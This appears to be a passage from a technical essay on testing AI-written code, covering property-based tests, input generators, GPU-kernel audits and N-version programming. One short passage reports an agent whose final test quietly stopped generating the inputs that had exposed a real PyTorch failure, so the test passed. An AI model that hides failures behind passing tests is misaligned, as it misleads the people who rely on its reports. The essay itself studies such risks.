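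Properties complement examples, because each can expose faults that the other misses. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) chose 16 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark whose official solutions contain faults, and had Claude 4 Sonnet write properties and examples for each. The properties and the examples each exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13.

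One of those successes had little to do with the property. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the property required only that the result not be negative, which a function that always returns 0 would satisfy. The official solution failed because it timed out on the larger inputs. The inputs also caused the five misses. For one function, every property test drew numbers of 1 or more, but the fault affected zero and negative numbers. A weak property with a good generator may therefore catch more faults than a strong property with a poor one.

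The two largest studies tested existing software written mostly by people, so they measure how well agents write properties rather than how often agents' own programs are wrong. Maaz and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests and produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. One report described a bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of a rounding problem. NumPy's maintainers accepted a correction.

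Another report came from a property that is not strictly true. The agent required a hash function, which turns data into a short identifying code, to give different codes for different inputs. No hash function with fixed-length codes can do this for all inputs, but accidental matches should be very rare. This function gave every list the same code, so the property still exposed a real fault.

Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent design, now with Claude Opus 5, to ten programs in five fields, including compilers, databases and system software. They sent 180 bug reports to the maintainers, who had confirmed 109 and rejected three by the time of writing. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and the remaining 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that stopped responding. In the other 156, the program ran normally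 but gave a wrong result, which a tester who watched only for crashes would have missed.

Some documented behaviour is hard to test because the program's output does not show it. The cronie manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not report how it has read a line. The agent tested this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings per file. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error meant that cronie had read the line as a setting rather than a job. To write this test, the agent had to know about the limit as well as the manual's rule.

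### False alarms

Reviewers reached very different conclusions about how many failures were real, partly because they judged different things.

| What people judged | Who judged it | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bug reports on Python packages, sampled from the 80% that a model scored highest (Maaz and colleagues) | Two of the researchers | 28 (56%) |
| The 21 reports with a full score on a revised scale (Maaz and colleagues) | The researchers | 18 (86%) |
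| 30 failures of the agent's finished tests in five fields (Naziri and colleagues) | Two of the researchers | 9 (30%) |
| 30 failures of tests by a simpler tool that never runs its own tests (Naziri and colleagues) | Two of the researchers | 4 (13%) |
| 112 bug reports on which maintainers had decided (Naziri and colleagues) | The maintainers | 109 (97%) |

The 30% figure is probably the most relevant for someone who runs an agent's properties and looks at every failure. It comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval is 17% to 48%. Naziri and colleagues counted a failure as real if it violated documented behaviour, exposed a security defect, or showed a disagreement with another implementation that specified the same behaviour. The maintainers' much higher rate came after a language model had discarded the apparent false alarms and the researchers had read and reproduced every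 bug they reported.

Deciding what counts as a fault is difficult even for people. The two reviewers of the 50 Python reports had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.69 in the five-field study, where the reviewers had agreed on criteria beforehand.

It is often hard to know what the software's developers intended. The agent that tested the Python packages checked that a function for calculating the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. The function returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar, and its maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

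Models also add their own requirements. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid unit tests written by language models. The most common problem, found in 28% of them, was that the test expected behaviour the specification had not requested. Another 15% were based on a misunderstanding of the function's description.

An agent that revises its tests after false alarms can also hide a real failure. In the five-field study, one agent found that a PyTorch function failed when the caller gave it no dimensions to rearrange. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Anyone who received only that test would have seen it pass. Asking the agent to list the inputs it excluded would reduce this risk.

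### When one model writes everything

Suppose the agent in the leap-year example first writes down the requirement as "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4", then writes both the function and a property from that sentence. The property requires the function to return true exactly when the year is divisible by 4, and the function satisfies it for every year. A million passing tests would be strong evidence that the program does what the agent wrote down. The program would still be wrong on 0.75% of the years from 1 to 9999, and the tests would miss these errors because the property is based on the same misreading as the function.

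The rule of three does not help here because this property detects none of the failures. However many tests pass, they do not bound how often the program departs from what the user wanted.

Experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that reading faulty code encourages this kind of error, since models that had seen the code wrote tests that detected fewer faults. Also giving these models the task description helped by only about two percentage points. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not bring them level with models that had not seen the code.

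Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they executed explained the difference. In many cases, the tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others but detected it more often. This suggests that the other tests reached the fault but expected the wrong answer. The researchers studied unit tests, so the size of the effect may differ for properties, but a model that infers a property from faulty code can likewise build the wrong answer into it.

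Writing the requirement in a formal language does not prevent misreadings. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes a specification that Claude Sonnet wrote for ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Claude merged these steps into a condition that blocked such messages. The specification was well formed, but a tool that checked properties against it would never examine this situation, which occurs in every election.

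### Better sources and better checks

The most direct remedy is to take properties from a source the agent did not write, such as documentation or a list of rules from the user. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested this at TD Bank with small Python tasks whose short descriptions omitted some edge cases. Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight tasks, and 30 had natural faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written some of the programs, then wrote tests from different information.

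| Information and method | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Short description only | 0 |
| Short description and a reminder to test edge cases | 18 |
| Short description, with properties and random inputs | 28 |
| Full rules in a paragraph | 27 |
| Full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Haeri and Ghelichi conclude that the content of the rules matters most. That is convincing for ordinary tests, but properties written without the rules detected almost as many faults as those written with them. The rules had a clearer advantage in avoiding false alarms. On three further tasks, tests written from the rules rejected no correct code, while tests written from the short description with the reminder about edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks.

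Two of the 15 sets of properties also rejected a correct program, because they required a function that reads Roman numerals to refuse "IIII". The rules prohibited only invalid characters, so the researchers counted this as an invented requirement. Many users would probably want the function to refuse "IIII", since the usual form is "IV". The properties may therefore have revealed a gap in the rules that only the user can settle.

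The method depends on the rules being complete. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests detected six of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. Every test passed on the other 24, so a user without the full list of rules would have had no sign that anything was missing. Haeri and Ghelichi still describe this as a visible failure, because all the remaining tests were correct. In a separate trial, they kept the correct rule but added a wrong one under which the faulty behavior was correct. The tests still detected all 30 faulty programs, but 15 of the 87 tests had the wrong expected result.

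*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but the models' tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults. Haeri and Ghelichi may have had better results because they used small tasks with rules that stated the edge cases directly. In the five-field study, the documentation stated 78% of the properties, yet most of the sampled failures were false alarms. Some of the incorrect tests required behaviour that the documentation did not specify.

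The evidence is weaker for having a different model write the properties than for hiding the code from the property writer. Holloway and colleagues rotated the models that wrote properties and concluded that the failure rates did not come from models favouring their own code. But rotating the models would not reveal a misreading that they all share. Sion and April gained nothing by switching to a verifier from another company. By contrast, hiding the code improved detection for all five models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested.

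People can also review the properties before relying on them. Tanaka and colleagues checked 146 property tests by hand and removed seven, five of them for errors in logic. Maaz and colleagues reviewed bug reports much more strictly. Three experts reviewed each high-priority report, averaging an hour of review per bug. The researchers discarded any report that one of the experts doubted, then checked the rest themselves. At that rate, human time costs far more than generating the reports.

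The person who asked for the program may be able to judge a property faster than an outside expert. For example, anyone who knows that 1900 was not a leap year can easily correct the property "a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4". Review probably catches wrong properties better than missing ones, because the reader has to think of a missing requirement without any prompt. Showing the user a wrong program that satisfies all the properties, as PROBE's second agent does for the first, might help them notice what is missing.

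### A proof with a missing requirement

Even if a test run finds no failures, untested inputs may violate the property, and the property may not cover everything the user wanted. A mathematical proof can show that the property holds for the untested inputs too, but not that it covers everything the user wanted.

Ten AI agents built the compression program lean-zip in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs. One of the main theorems is the round-trip property that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged, but the agents proved further results about the compression method.

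In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes giving the code to a Claude agent for testing. The programmer had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early because it knew about the proofs. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program about 105.8 million times over roughly 19 hours and found two bugs.

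The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the program, so the bug resulted from a missing requirement. More round-trip tests could not have found it, because compressing and decompressing data does not involve reading an archive.

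The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program depends on to run. To reserve memory for an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 to the requested size. If the request is for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program can then write past the end of the reserved memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. Proofs in Lean assume that the runtime works, so a theorem about lean-zip could not have ruled out this bug.

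The post also gives the main objection to treating this as a failure of proof. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified part of the C compiler CompCert but none in its verified optimisation steps.

This is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them, although users also depend on the archive reader and the runtime. The fuzzers looked only for crashes and memory errors, so the evidence that lean-zip decompresses data correctly comes from the proof, not from the 105.8 million runs. They could find the bug in the archive reader without a stated requirement because a crash is wrong under almost any specification. They would not have detected a bug that made the archive reader save a file under the wrong name, because it would not have caused a crash.

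## Choosing the test inputs

Even a perfect oracle can't detect a failure if the generator never draws an input that triggers it. The leap-year function, for example, passes every test if the generator draws only years from 1901 to 2099. A tester therefore needs to know which inputs a generator draws often, rarely or never.

### How a generator builds an input

A generator builds each input from a series of random choices. For a database test, it might choose the number of rows in a table and then a key and value for each row. The range and probabilities of each choice determine which tables the tests can reach.

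One test from the five-field study shows how much these ranges matter. Naziri and colleagues' agent tested PostgreSQL, a widely used database, on tables of one to nine rows. Each row had a sort key that was either a whole number from 0 to 4 or empty. With only six possible keys, every table of seven or more rows contains a tie, meaning at least two rows with the same key. The test exposed a bug on a table of three rows, two of them tied. If the generator had drawn keys evenly from all 32-bit integers, any two rows would have had a 1 in 2^32 chance of a tie. Nine rows form 36 pairs, so only about one in 120 million nine-row tables would have contained a tie.

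Small ranges also exclude inputs. A generator that stops at nine rows can't reveal a fault that appears only when a table no longer fits in memory. Most generators limit input size because large inputs make tests slow. A common compromise is to draw mostly small inputs and an occasional large one. But if only one test in 1,000 uses a large table, a run of 100 tests has a 90% chance of containing none.

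### Inputs that the test discards

When a property holds only under a condition, discarding the inputs that don't meet it changes the test distribution. In the earlier example of inserting a number into a sorted list, suppose the generator draws lengths from 0 to 10 with equal probability and fills each list with different random numbers. A list of *n* different numbers is in ascending order with probability 1/*n*!, which is one in 120 for five numbers and one in 3.6 million for ten. About 92% of the lists that meet the condition have at most two elements, and only 0.4% have five or more. The tool may therefore report 100 passing tests without trying any list of five numbers.

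It is better to draw any list and sort it before the test. The test then discards nothing, and long lists are as common as short ones.

Discarding inputs can also hide failures. The PostgreSQL test discarded every query that the server rejected, and a similar test discarded every program that the compiler Clang failed to compile. If PostgreSQL or Clang had rejected a valid input, the test would have missed the failure. Counting the discarded inputs and reading a few of them would reduce this risk.

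The agent's instructions made such gaps more likely by having it prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones. This is a reasonable way to limit false alarms, but it makes a run with no failures weaker evidence that the program is correct.

### Generators that are too careful

A generator that produces only valid inputs may have to restrict their form. For example, correct C compilers can disagree when the language leaves a result undefined, as it does when the sum of two signed integers is too large. Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built for their compiler tests, avoids this problem partly by wrapping each risky arithmetic operation in a safety check. These checks separate operations that a compiler might otherwise simplify together, so some of the compiler's simplification code gets little or no testing.

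Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson write in *CSMITHEDGE* that compilers become "immune" to a generator after long testing. They quote John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, who reported in 2019 that a million tests of the LLVM compiler had found no crashes or wrong code. By the rule of three, this result puts the failure rate at no more than three in a million, but only for the kind of program Csmith generates.

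CsmithEdge relaxes Csmith's rules. It removes safety checks that a particular program turns out not to need, and it sometimes allows risky constructs, such as an array access that may be out of bounds, so some of its programs are invalid. When two compilers disagree about a program, CsmithEdge checks for undefined behaviour before treating the difference as a bug.

Over six months, Even-Mendoza and colleagues regularly ran both generators on recent versions of GCC and LLVM, and they also ran them for 24 hours on Microsoft's compiler. CsmithEdge exposed seven previously unknown bugs that made a compiler silently produce wrong code, while Csmith exposed none. Five of the bugs were in GCC, one was in LLVM and one was in Microsoft's compiler. The LLVM bug affected versions released both before and after Regehr's million tests, so it was probably present during those tests.

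One of the GCC bugs concerned the rule that "A or B" must not evaluate B if A is true. In the test program, B set a variable to 1. The variable should have stayed at 0, but the compiled program printed 1. Only the relaxed arithmetic checks exposed this bug.

Csmith produced 346 usable programs an hour, compared with about 215 for CsmithEdge, but it found no bugs. A tester who judged the generators by the number of tests they ran would have chosen Csmith.

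In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) argue that a generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, not because the compiler has none left. Their new generator, YARPGen, found more than 220 bugs in three compilers over two years. Many of its features make exact coincidences between values more likely. For example, some compiler simplifications apply only if one constant in a formula is the negative of another, so YARPGen stores the constants it has used and later reuses them or their negatives. It also favours small numbers and numbers close to the largest their type can hold.

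YARPGen also varies the probabilities. One test program may use a certain type for 85% of its variables and the next for only 3%. With fixed probabilities, the programs would differ but have much the same mixture of features.

These techniques matter because some bugs are extremely rare even in a good test distribution. Livinskii and colleagues report that one bug may affect 1% of test programs and another only 0.0001%. You need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the first bug, and about 3 million for the same chance of seeing the second.

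Varying the probabilities doesn't help find bugs that require features the generator can't produce, such as function calls and strings in YARPGen's case. YARPGen's developers chose its variations using their knowledge of compilers and doubted that anyone could usefully automate this. Even-Mendoza and colleagues mention a report that LLVM has since become immune to YARPGen too.

### States that a single input cannot create

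Some faults appear only after a long series of operations. Suppose an agent writes a queue that holds up to 100 messages but loses one when it is full. A test that stops after 50 operations cannot fill the queue. A generator that adds or removes a message with equal probability needs about 10,000 operations on average to fill it, because the removals keep undoing the additions.

If the generator adds a message 90% of the time, the queue fills up after about 125 operations. But the queue is rarely empty, so bugs in how the program handles an empty queue are harder to find. Drawing a new probability of adding a message for each test, as YARPGen does for its own choices, covers both full and empty queues, provided the sequences are long enough.

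The time of day or the date can also be a hidden input. A program that renews a subscription by adding one to the current year fails on 29 February, because the next year has no such date. The generator may vary the customer and the price, but the date still comes from the computer's clock. A test run on a random day has a 1 in 1,461 chance of falling on 29 February, however many customers it tries. The tester can fix this by letting the generator set the date.

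Programs that do several things at once have another hidden input, the order in which the steps happen. If two customers request the last seat on a flight at the same moment, a faulty booking program may sell it twice. Tests that send one request at a time miss this fault. Even when a test sends both requests together, it may pass or fail depending on timing, so a single pass is weak evidence that the program is correct. Repeating the test helps somewhat, but a tool that controls the order of the steps can test the risky orders directly.

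The operating system can also put a program into states that no input data would produce. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, a July 2026 report by the security company Trail of Bits, which was working with OpenAI, describes an example in zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzers had long tested zlib's file functions by passing them random data. The OpenAI model wrote new tests, and the most successful of these exposed bugs that depended on backpressure. Backpressure occurs when a program produces data faster than the receiver can take it, so the operating system makes the program wait or accepts only part of the data. According to Trail of Bits, the bugs occurred in valid states of the file functions that only backpressure could create.

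The company withheld details of the bugs until the maintainers could fix them, so outsiders could not judge from the report how serious they were. But the case shows that a tester may need to control how much data the operating system accepts as well as what the data contains. The model also compiled zlib with unusual settings, because the default version leaves out some of the code.

### Boundary values, constants and coverage

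Faults often occur at the edges of a range, so testers usually add boundary values, such as an empty list, the largest allowed number, or sizes just above and below a limit. But the tester has to know where the boundaries are. The leap-year function is correct at both ends of the range from 1 to 9999. The boundary that matters is the century, which a tester can learn only from the Gregorian rule.

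A generator can also take constants from the program's source code. If a program treats order number 73,914,206 differently, random 32-bit numbers will almost never match it, but a generator that uses the program's constants can try it at once. This works poorly when the fault is a missing check. The only constant in the faulty leap-year function is 4, because the agent left out the checks for 100 and 400. A generator that took its constants from the written leap-year rule would try the year 100 and expose the fault. Source constants also don't help much when the program calculates the special value instead of storing it.

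If a rare branch requires three conditions, a coverage-guided fuzzer can satisfy them one at a time instead of all at once. It can't make gradual progress on a single comparison with a 32-bit constant, because every wrong guess follows the same path. Some fuzzers therefore split the comparison into four parts of one byte each. A byte has only 256 possible values, so about 1,000 guesses can replace 4 billion. But coverage feedback can't guide a fuzzer towards the century fault, because tests can execute all the code without triggering it.

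Language models can write generators much faster than people can, but specialised fuzzers still cover more of the code in some large programs. Naziri and colleagues ran their agent's tests and several fuzzers for 12 hours each. The agent's tests covered 73% to 79% as many branches as the best fuzzer on GCC and Clang, and 85% as many on PostgreSQL. On a set of functions from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent's tests covered 1.1 to 1.4 times as many branches as the two fuzzers tested on them.

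The comparison on compilers and PostgreSQL favoured the fuzzers because the researchers measured coverage of the whole program. The fuzzers could exercise all of it, while the agent's tests targeted 30 features of each program. On PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests did better. The two compiler fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, and the agent's tests found 4 that neither fuzzer found. Because the two approaches exposed different faults, a tester with the resources to run both should probably do so.

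### GPU kernels and the size of the input

The best evidence on how inputs affect the testing of AI-written programs comes from GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs one step of a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. AI agents write many kernels because a faster one can save a lot of computing time, and the slower original serves as a reference. KernelBench, a common benchmark, compares a kernel with its reference on five random inputs of the same shape (number of rows, columns and so on).

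Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested this practice with planted faults. One was in a kernel for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Softmax replaces each number *x* with e^*x*, then divides each result by their sum. The kernel processes the row in a block whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers might leave one place unused in a block of four. A correct kernel fills that place with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel fills it with 0, which adds e^0 = 1. For a row of three zeros, the correct shares are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel would return 1/4 each. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the fault has no effect.

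The faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes and 6 of 10 with boundary sizes, but none of 10 with regular sizes. Some of the boundary-size tests probably passed because a row of one number leaves no unused place. A large number in the row can also hide the fault, because an extra 1 hardly changes a sum that includes e^9, which is about 8,100.

Sarkar tested 24 kernels, nine of them faulty. A check that used a fixed input shape accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar's tests, which varied the shape and used stricter tolerances, rejected all nine and accepted the 15 correct ones. The faults were planted and modelled on known mistakes by language models, not taken from model output, so the experiment shows which mistakes a fixed shape can hide but doesn't measure how often models make them.

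*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven ways of generating inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, with eight tests of each kernel.

| Inputs | Tests of faulty kernels that failed | Tests of correct kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including infinities and NaN | 99% | 94% |
| Ordinary values with some infinities, zeros and NaN | 94% | 73% |
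| Boundary sizes (1, 3 and 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed sizes, both kinds of number (the default) | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes (128, 256 and 512) | 64% | 0% |

NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of a calculation with no valid answer, such as 0 divided by 0. The test in the first row fails on 99% of faulty kernels, but it also fails on 94% of correct ones (last column), so it barely distinguishes between them. The false alarms occurred because the oracle rejected any output containing NaN, even when the reference also returned NaN. Sarkar acknowledges that the data can't show how many of the failures on faulty kernels occurred for the same reason.

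Sarkar recommends boundary sizes as the standard check because they had the highest detection rate without false alarms. The evidence for preferring them to the default mixture is weak, because the difference is five tests out of 80. Boundary sizes also did worse on one faulty attention kernel, which failed two of eight tests with them and four of eight with the default. That kernel omits a division by the square root of *D*, one of the input's dimensions. When *D* is 1, the division changes nothing, so a very small input can hide the fault.

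The percentages also count failed tests rather than faults found, which makes the default look worse than it is. Another softmax fault caused 25% of the default tests to fail, so 11 such tests would give a 95% chance of detecting it. None of the tests with regular sizes detected it, and if those sizes can't trigger the fault, running more of those tests won't help. A mixture of regular and awkward sizes is therefore safer than either alone.

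### Faults that ordinary values hide

Varying the size isn't enough if a fault depends on the values in the input. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's differential testing. Their tool, DIRIGO, found faults in 600 of them, or 8.6%. None of these faults had been planted.

In one example, the kernel should add up 64 numbers but stops one step early and adds only half of them. The program then applies GELU, a function that returns almost 0 for any strongly negative number. With KernelBench's random inputs, the numbers to be added are nearly all negative. The correct sum might be −14 and the faulty one −7, but GELU turns both into almost 0. The difference would exceed the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 only if the faulty sum were above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the faulty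 sum never rose above −3.7.

Coverage feedback would not have helped, because the kernel executes the same instructions whatever numbers it receives. A generator that sometimes drew mostly positive numbers probably would have exposed the fault. The fault would never affect a model whose values at this point are always strongly negative, but someone who reused the kernel elsewhere could get badly wrong results.

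DIRIGO avoids guessing such values. It picks one position in the output and derives a formula for the value there in each program. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, then looks for any input that makes the formulas differ. This works well if a fault affects many positions, even when very few inputs trigger it. DIRIGO found the fault by comparing formulas in 226 of the 600 faulty kernels, and in 218 of these the first position it tried was enough. Biberstein and colleagues confirmed each of the 226 by running the original programs on an input that made their outputs clearly differ.

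The other 374 kernels broke the rules for GPU programs, for example by reading outside an array. In 220 kernels, the fault was in how parallel threads wait for one another. Such a kernel may pass a test because the threads happen to finish in a harmless order.

The 600 faulty kernels contain fewer than 600 distinct mistakes, because many kernels in the collection are near-copies of each other. The faulty ones came from 68 of the 100 tasks. DIRIGO was inconclusive on another 3,047 kernels, so the true share of faulty kernels may well be higher than 8.6%. It also checks only the original input shape and treats numbers as exact, so it can't find faults that depend on another shape or on rounding.

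### An audit of accepted kernels

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) used a wider range of inputs to test 2,638 kernels from another research group's public collection. The group's own test system had apparently accepted all of them. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if the system had recorded a speed-up for it.

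They checked ten requirements, which they call contracts. For example, a kernel must work on other shapes, handle very large and very small numbers, and return the same output when run repeatedly on the same input. Some of these checks involve a tolerance, so a critic could blame a failure on an overly strict threshold. Others need no tolerance, such as the check that puts NaN and infinite values at known positions in the input and requires the kernel's output to have them in the same places as the reference's output.

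| Result | With all checks | Without the check for NaN and infinite values |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels that broke at least one contract | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| Kernels that failed a check needing no tolerance | 39.5% | 8.7% |

KernelBench's standard check accepted 93.7% of the same kernels. It accepted 1,487 that failed the audit and rejected only 14 that passed it.

Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is offered as a direct replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so that module defines the correct behaviour. If the module returns NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the replacement has changed the result. This is their reply to the objection that the 39.5% mostly concerns inputs the kernels' writers may never have meant to support. They add that NaN is a useful warning during model training. Errors in their own kernels produced NaN twice during development, and they noticed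 these errors only because the kernels passed the NaN on.

The reply is convincing on whether these kernels can replace the originals in every case, but it doesn't show how often users would get wrong results. That depends on how often their data contains NaN or infinite values. For someone whose data never does, 8.7% is the more relevant of the two figures for checks without a tolerance. Even then, the remaining kernels may be wrong. Of the kernels to which the checks applied, 18.1% failed on a new shape and 23.6% returned wrong values on a mix of ordinary and extreme numbers. One kernel returned NaN when every input number was a million. Some of these failures depend on the chosen tolerance, though.

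Shah and Shrestha also examined by hand 31 kernels that passed KernelBench's check but failed theirs. They judged 16 to be clearly broken and 8 to have real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance. The other 7 were outside the audit's scope. They picked the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't apply to the whole collection, but some of the audit's rejections seem debatable.

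Shah and Shrestha got milder results from a second collection, 213 kernels from an archive by the company Sakana AI. They excluded the precision checks because these kernels were written for only one kind of number. Even so, 43 kernels (20.2%) failed, 37 of them on a new shape, and only one returned wrong values on the original shape. Biberstein and colleagues found many more wrong results in kernels from the same archive, but their kernels combined several operations, while those in the audit performed only one. A later operation can hide an earlier mistake, as GELU did, so random inputs are probably less reliable for the combined kernels.

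## Choosing a reference program

Differential testing cannot detect a failure if the reference gives the same wrong output as the program under test. Testers choosing a reference should therefore consider which errors the two programs are likely to share, as well as how many errors the reference has.

| Reference | Errors it can expose | Errors it may share |
|---|---|---|
| An older version of the program | Mistakes in a rewrite, translation or speed-up | Any older fault that the agent copied |
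| An established program written by people | Misreadings of a standard that both programs follow | Well-known errors that other programs imitate |
| A short, slow model | Mistakes in the fast or complicated parts of the program | A misreading of the request, if the same agent wrote both |
| A second program by an AI agent | Slips that only one agent made | Mistakes that many people and models make on the same hard inputs |

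Comparing a program with an older version shows only whether the behaviour has changed. If the old program lacks the century rule for leap years, a faithful translation gives the same output for every year, so the comparison misses the error.

Established programs are attractive as references because they already exist and have had many users. A post on Regehr's blog makes this point about C compilers, dozens of which were written independently. But long use doesn't remove every error. For example, one established spreadsheet program treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't.

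A short reference program has fewer places for mistakes, and a person can read all of it. It is less useful if an agent misreads the request and writes both the reference and the program being tested, because both may contain the same misunderstanding.

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, means writing several programs from one specification, running them side by side and using the output that most of them agree on. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was a major obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so the main question now is how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

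The agent that writes the second program should not see the first one. An agent that starts from a faulty program can easily carry the fault over, just as the models in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues wrote less effective tests after reading faulty code.

### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why two programs usually fail on the same input more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the programmers never communicate. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, both will usually fail on more than one input in a million.

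Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly produced program for the task fails on input *x*. The average failure rate of a program is E[θ], where E stands for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. For a particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives E[θ²]. Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[θ])² instead. The difference between the two,

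E[θ²] − (E[θ])²,

is the variance of θ. It is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than the multiplication predicts.

Suppose 40% of programs fail on each of the hardest 0.1% of inputs, and no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004. In a million tests, the expected numbers of failures are:

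| Event | If failures were independent | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 400 | 400 |
| Two programs both fail | 0.16 | 160 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 0.48 | 352 |

The two programs fail on the same input 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. If one fails on an input, the other also fails with probability 40%, not 0.04%. The factor of 1,000 is one divided by the share of hard inputs, so multiplying the two failure rates is most misleading when failures are rare.

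A vote among three programs reduces the failures only from 400 to 352 here. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, the vote would increase failures from 600 to 648, because the wrong programs would usually be in the majority. Eckhardt and Lee give another example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but their model required 17. They had to invent the distribution of θ because nobody had measured one.

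These results are averages over all the programs that people might write. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may have failure regions that don't overlap. The tester can't tell in advance whether a given pair has this property.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Eckhardt and Lee count two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ. That makes sense for a flight control system, which needs a correct output. But a tester who compares the two outputs will miss the problem only if the wrong outputs are identical.

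In the example, suppose the 40% of programs that fail on a hard input split evenly among four different wrong answers. Two programs then give the same wrong answer with probability 4 × 0.1² = 4%. In a million tests, comparing their outputs would miss 40 of the 160 shared failures and expose the other 120.

A leap-year function can return only "yes" or "no", so two functions that are both wrong about the same year always agree. Two wrong answers are more likely to differ when the output is more detailed. If the programs calculate intermediate results, comparing those too makes it less likely that a shared failure goes unnoticed.

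### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the early 1980s, some engineers proposed an inexpensive way to test safety-critical software. They would write the program twice, run both versions on many inputs, and assume the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), pointed out that this works only if separately written programs rarely contain the same mistake, and tested whether that was true.

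Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They recorded a failure if the program crashed or any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from the corresponding result of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases.

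Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 126 cases.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. If a tester had used the Irvine program as the reference for the Virginia one, and the two had given the same wrong results on those 323 cases, the comparison would have exposed none of the Virginia program's failures. The two would have differed only on the other 613 cases where the Irvine program failed.

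Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

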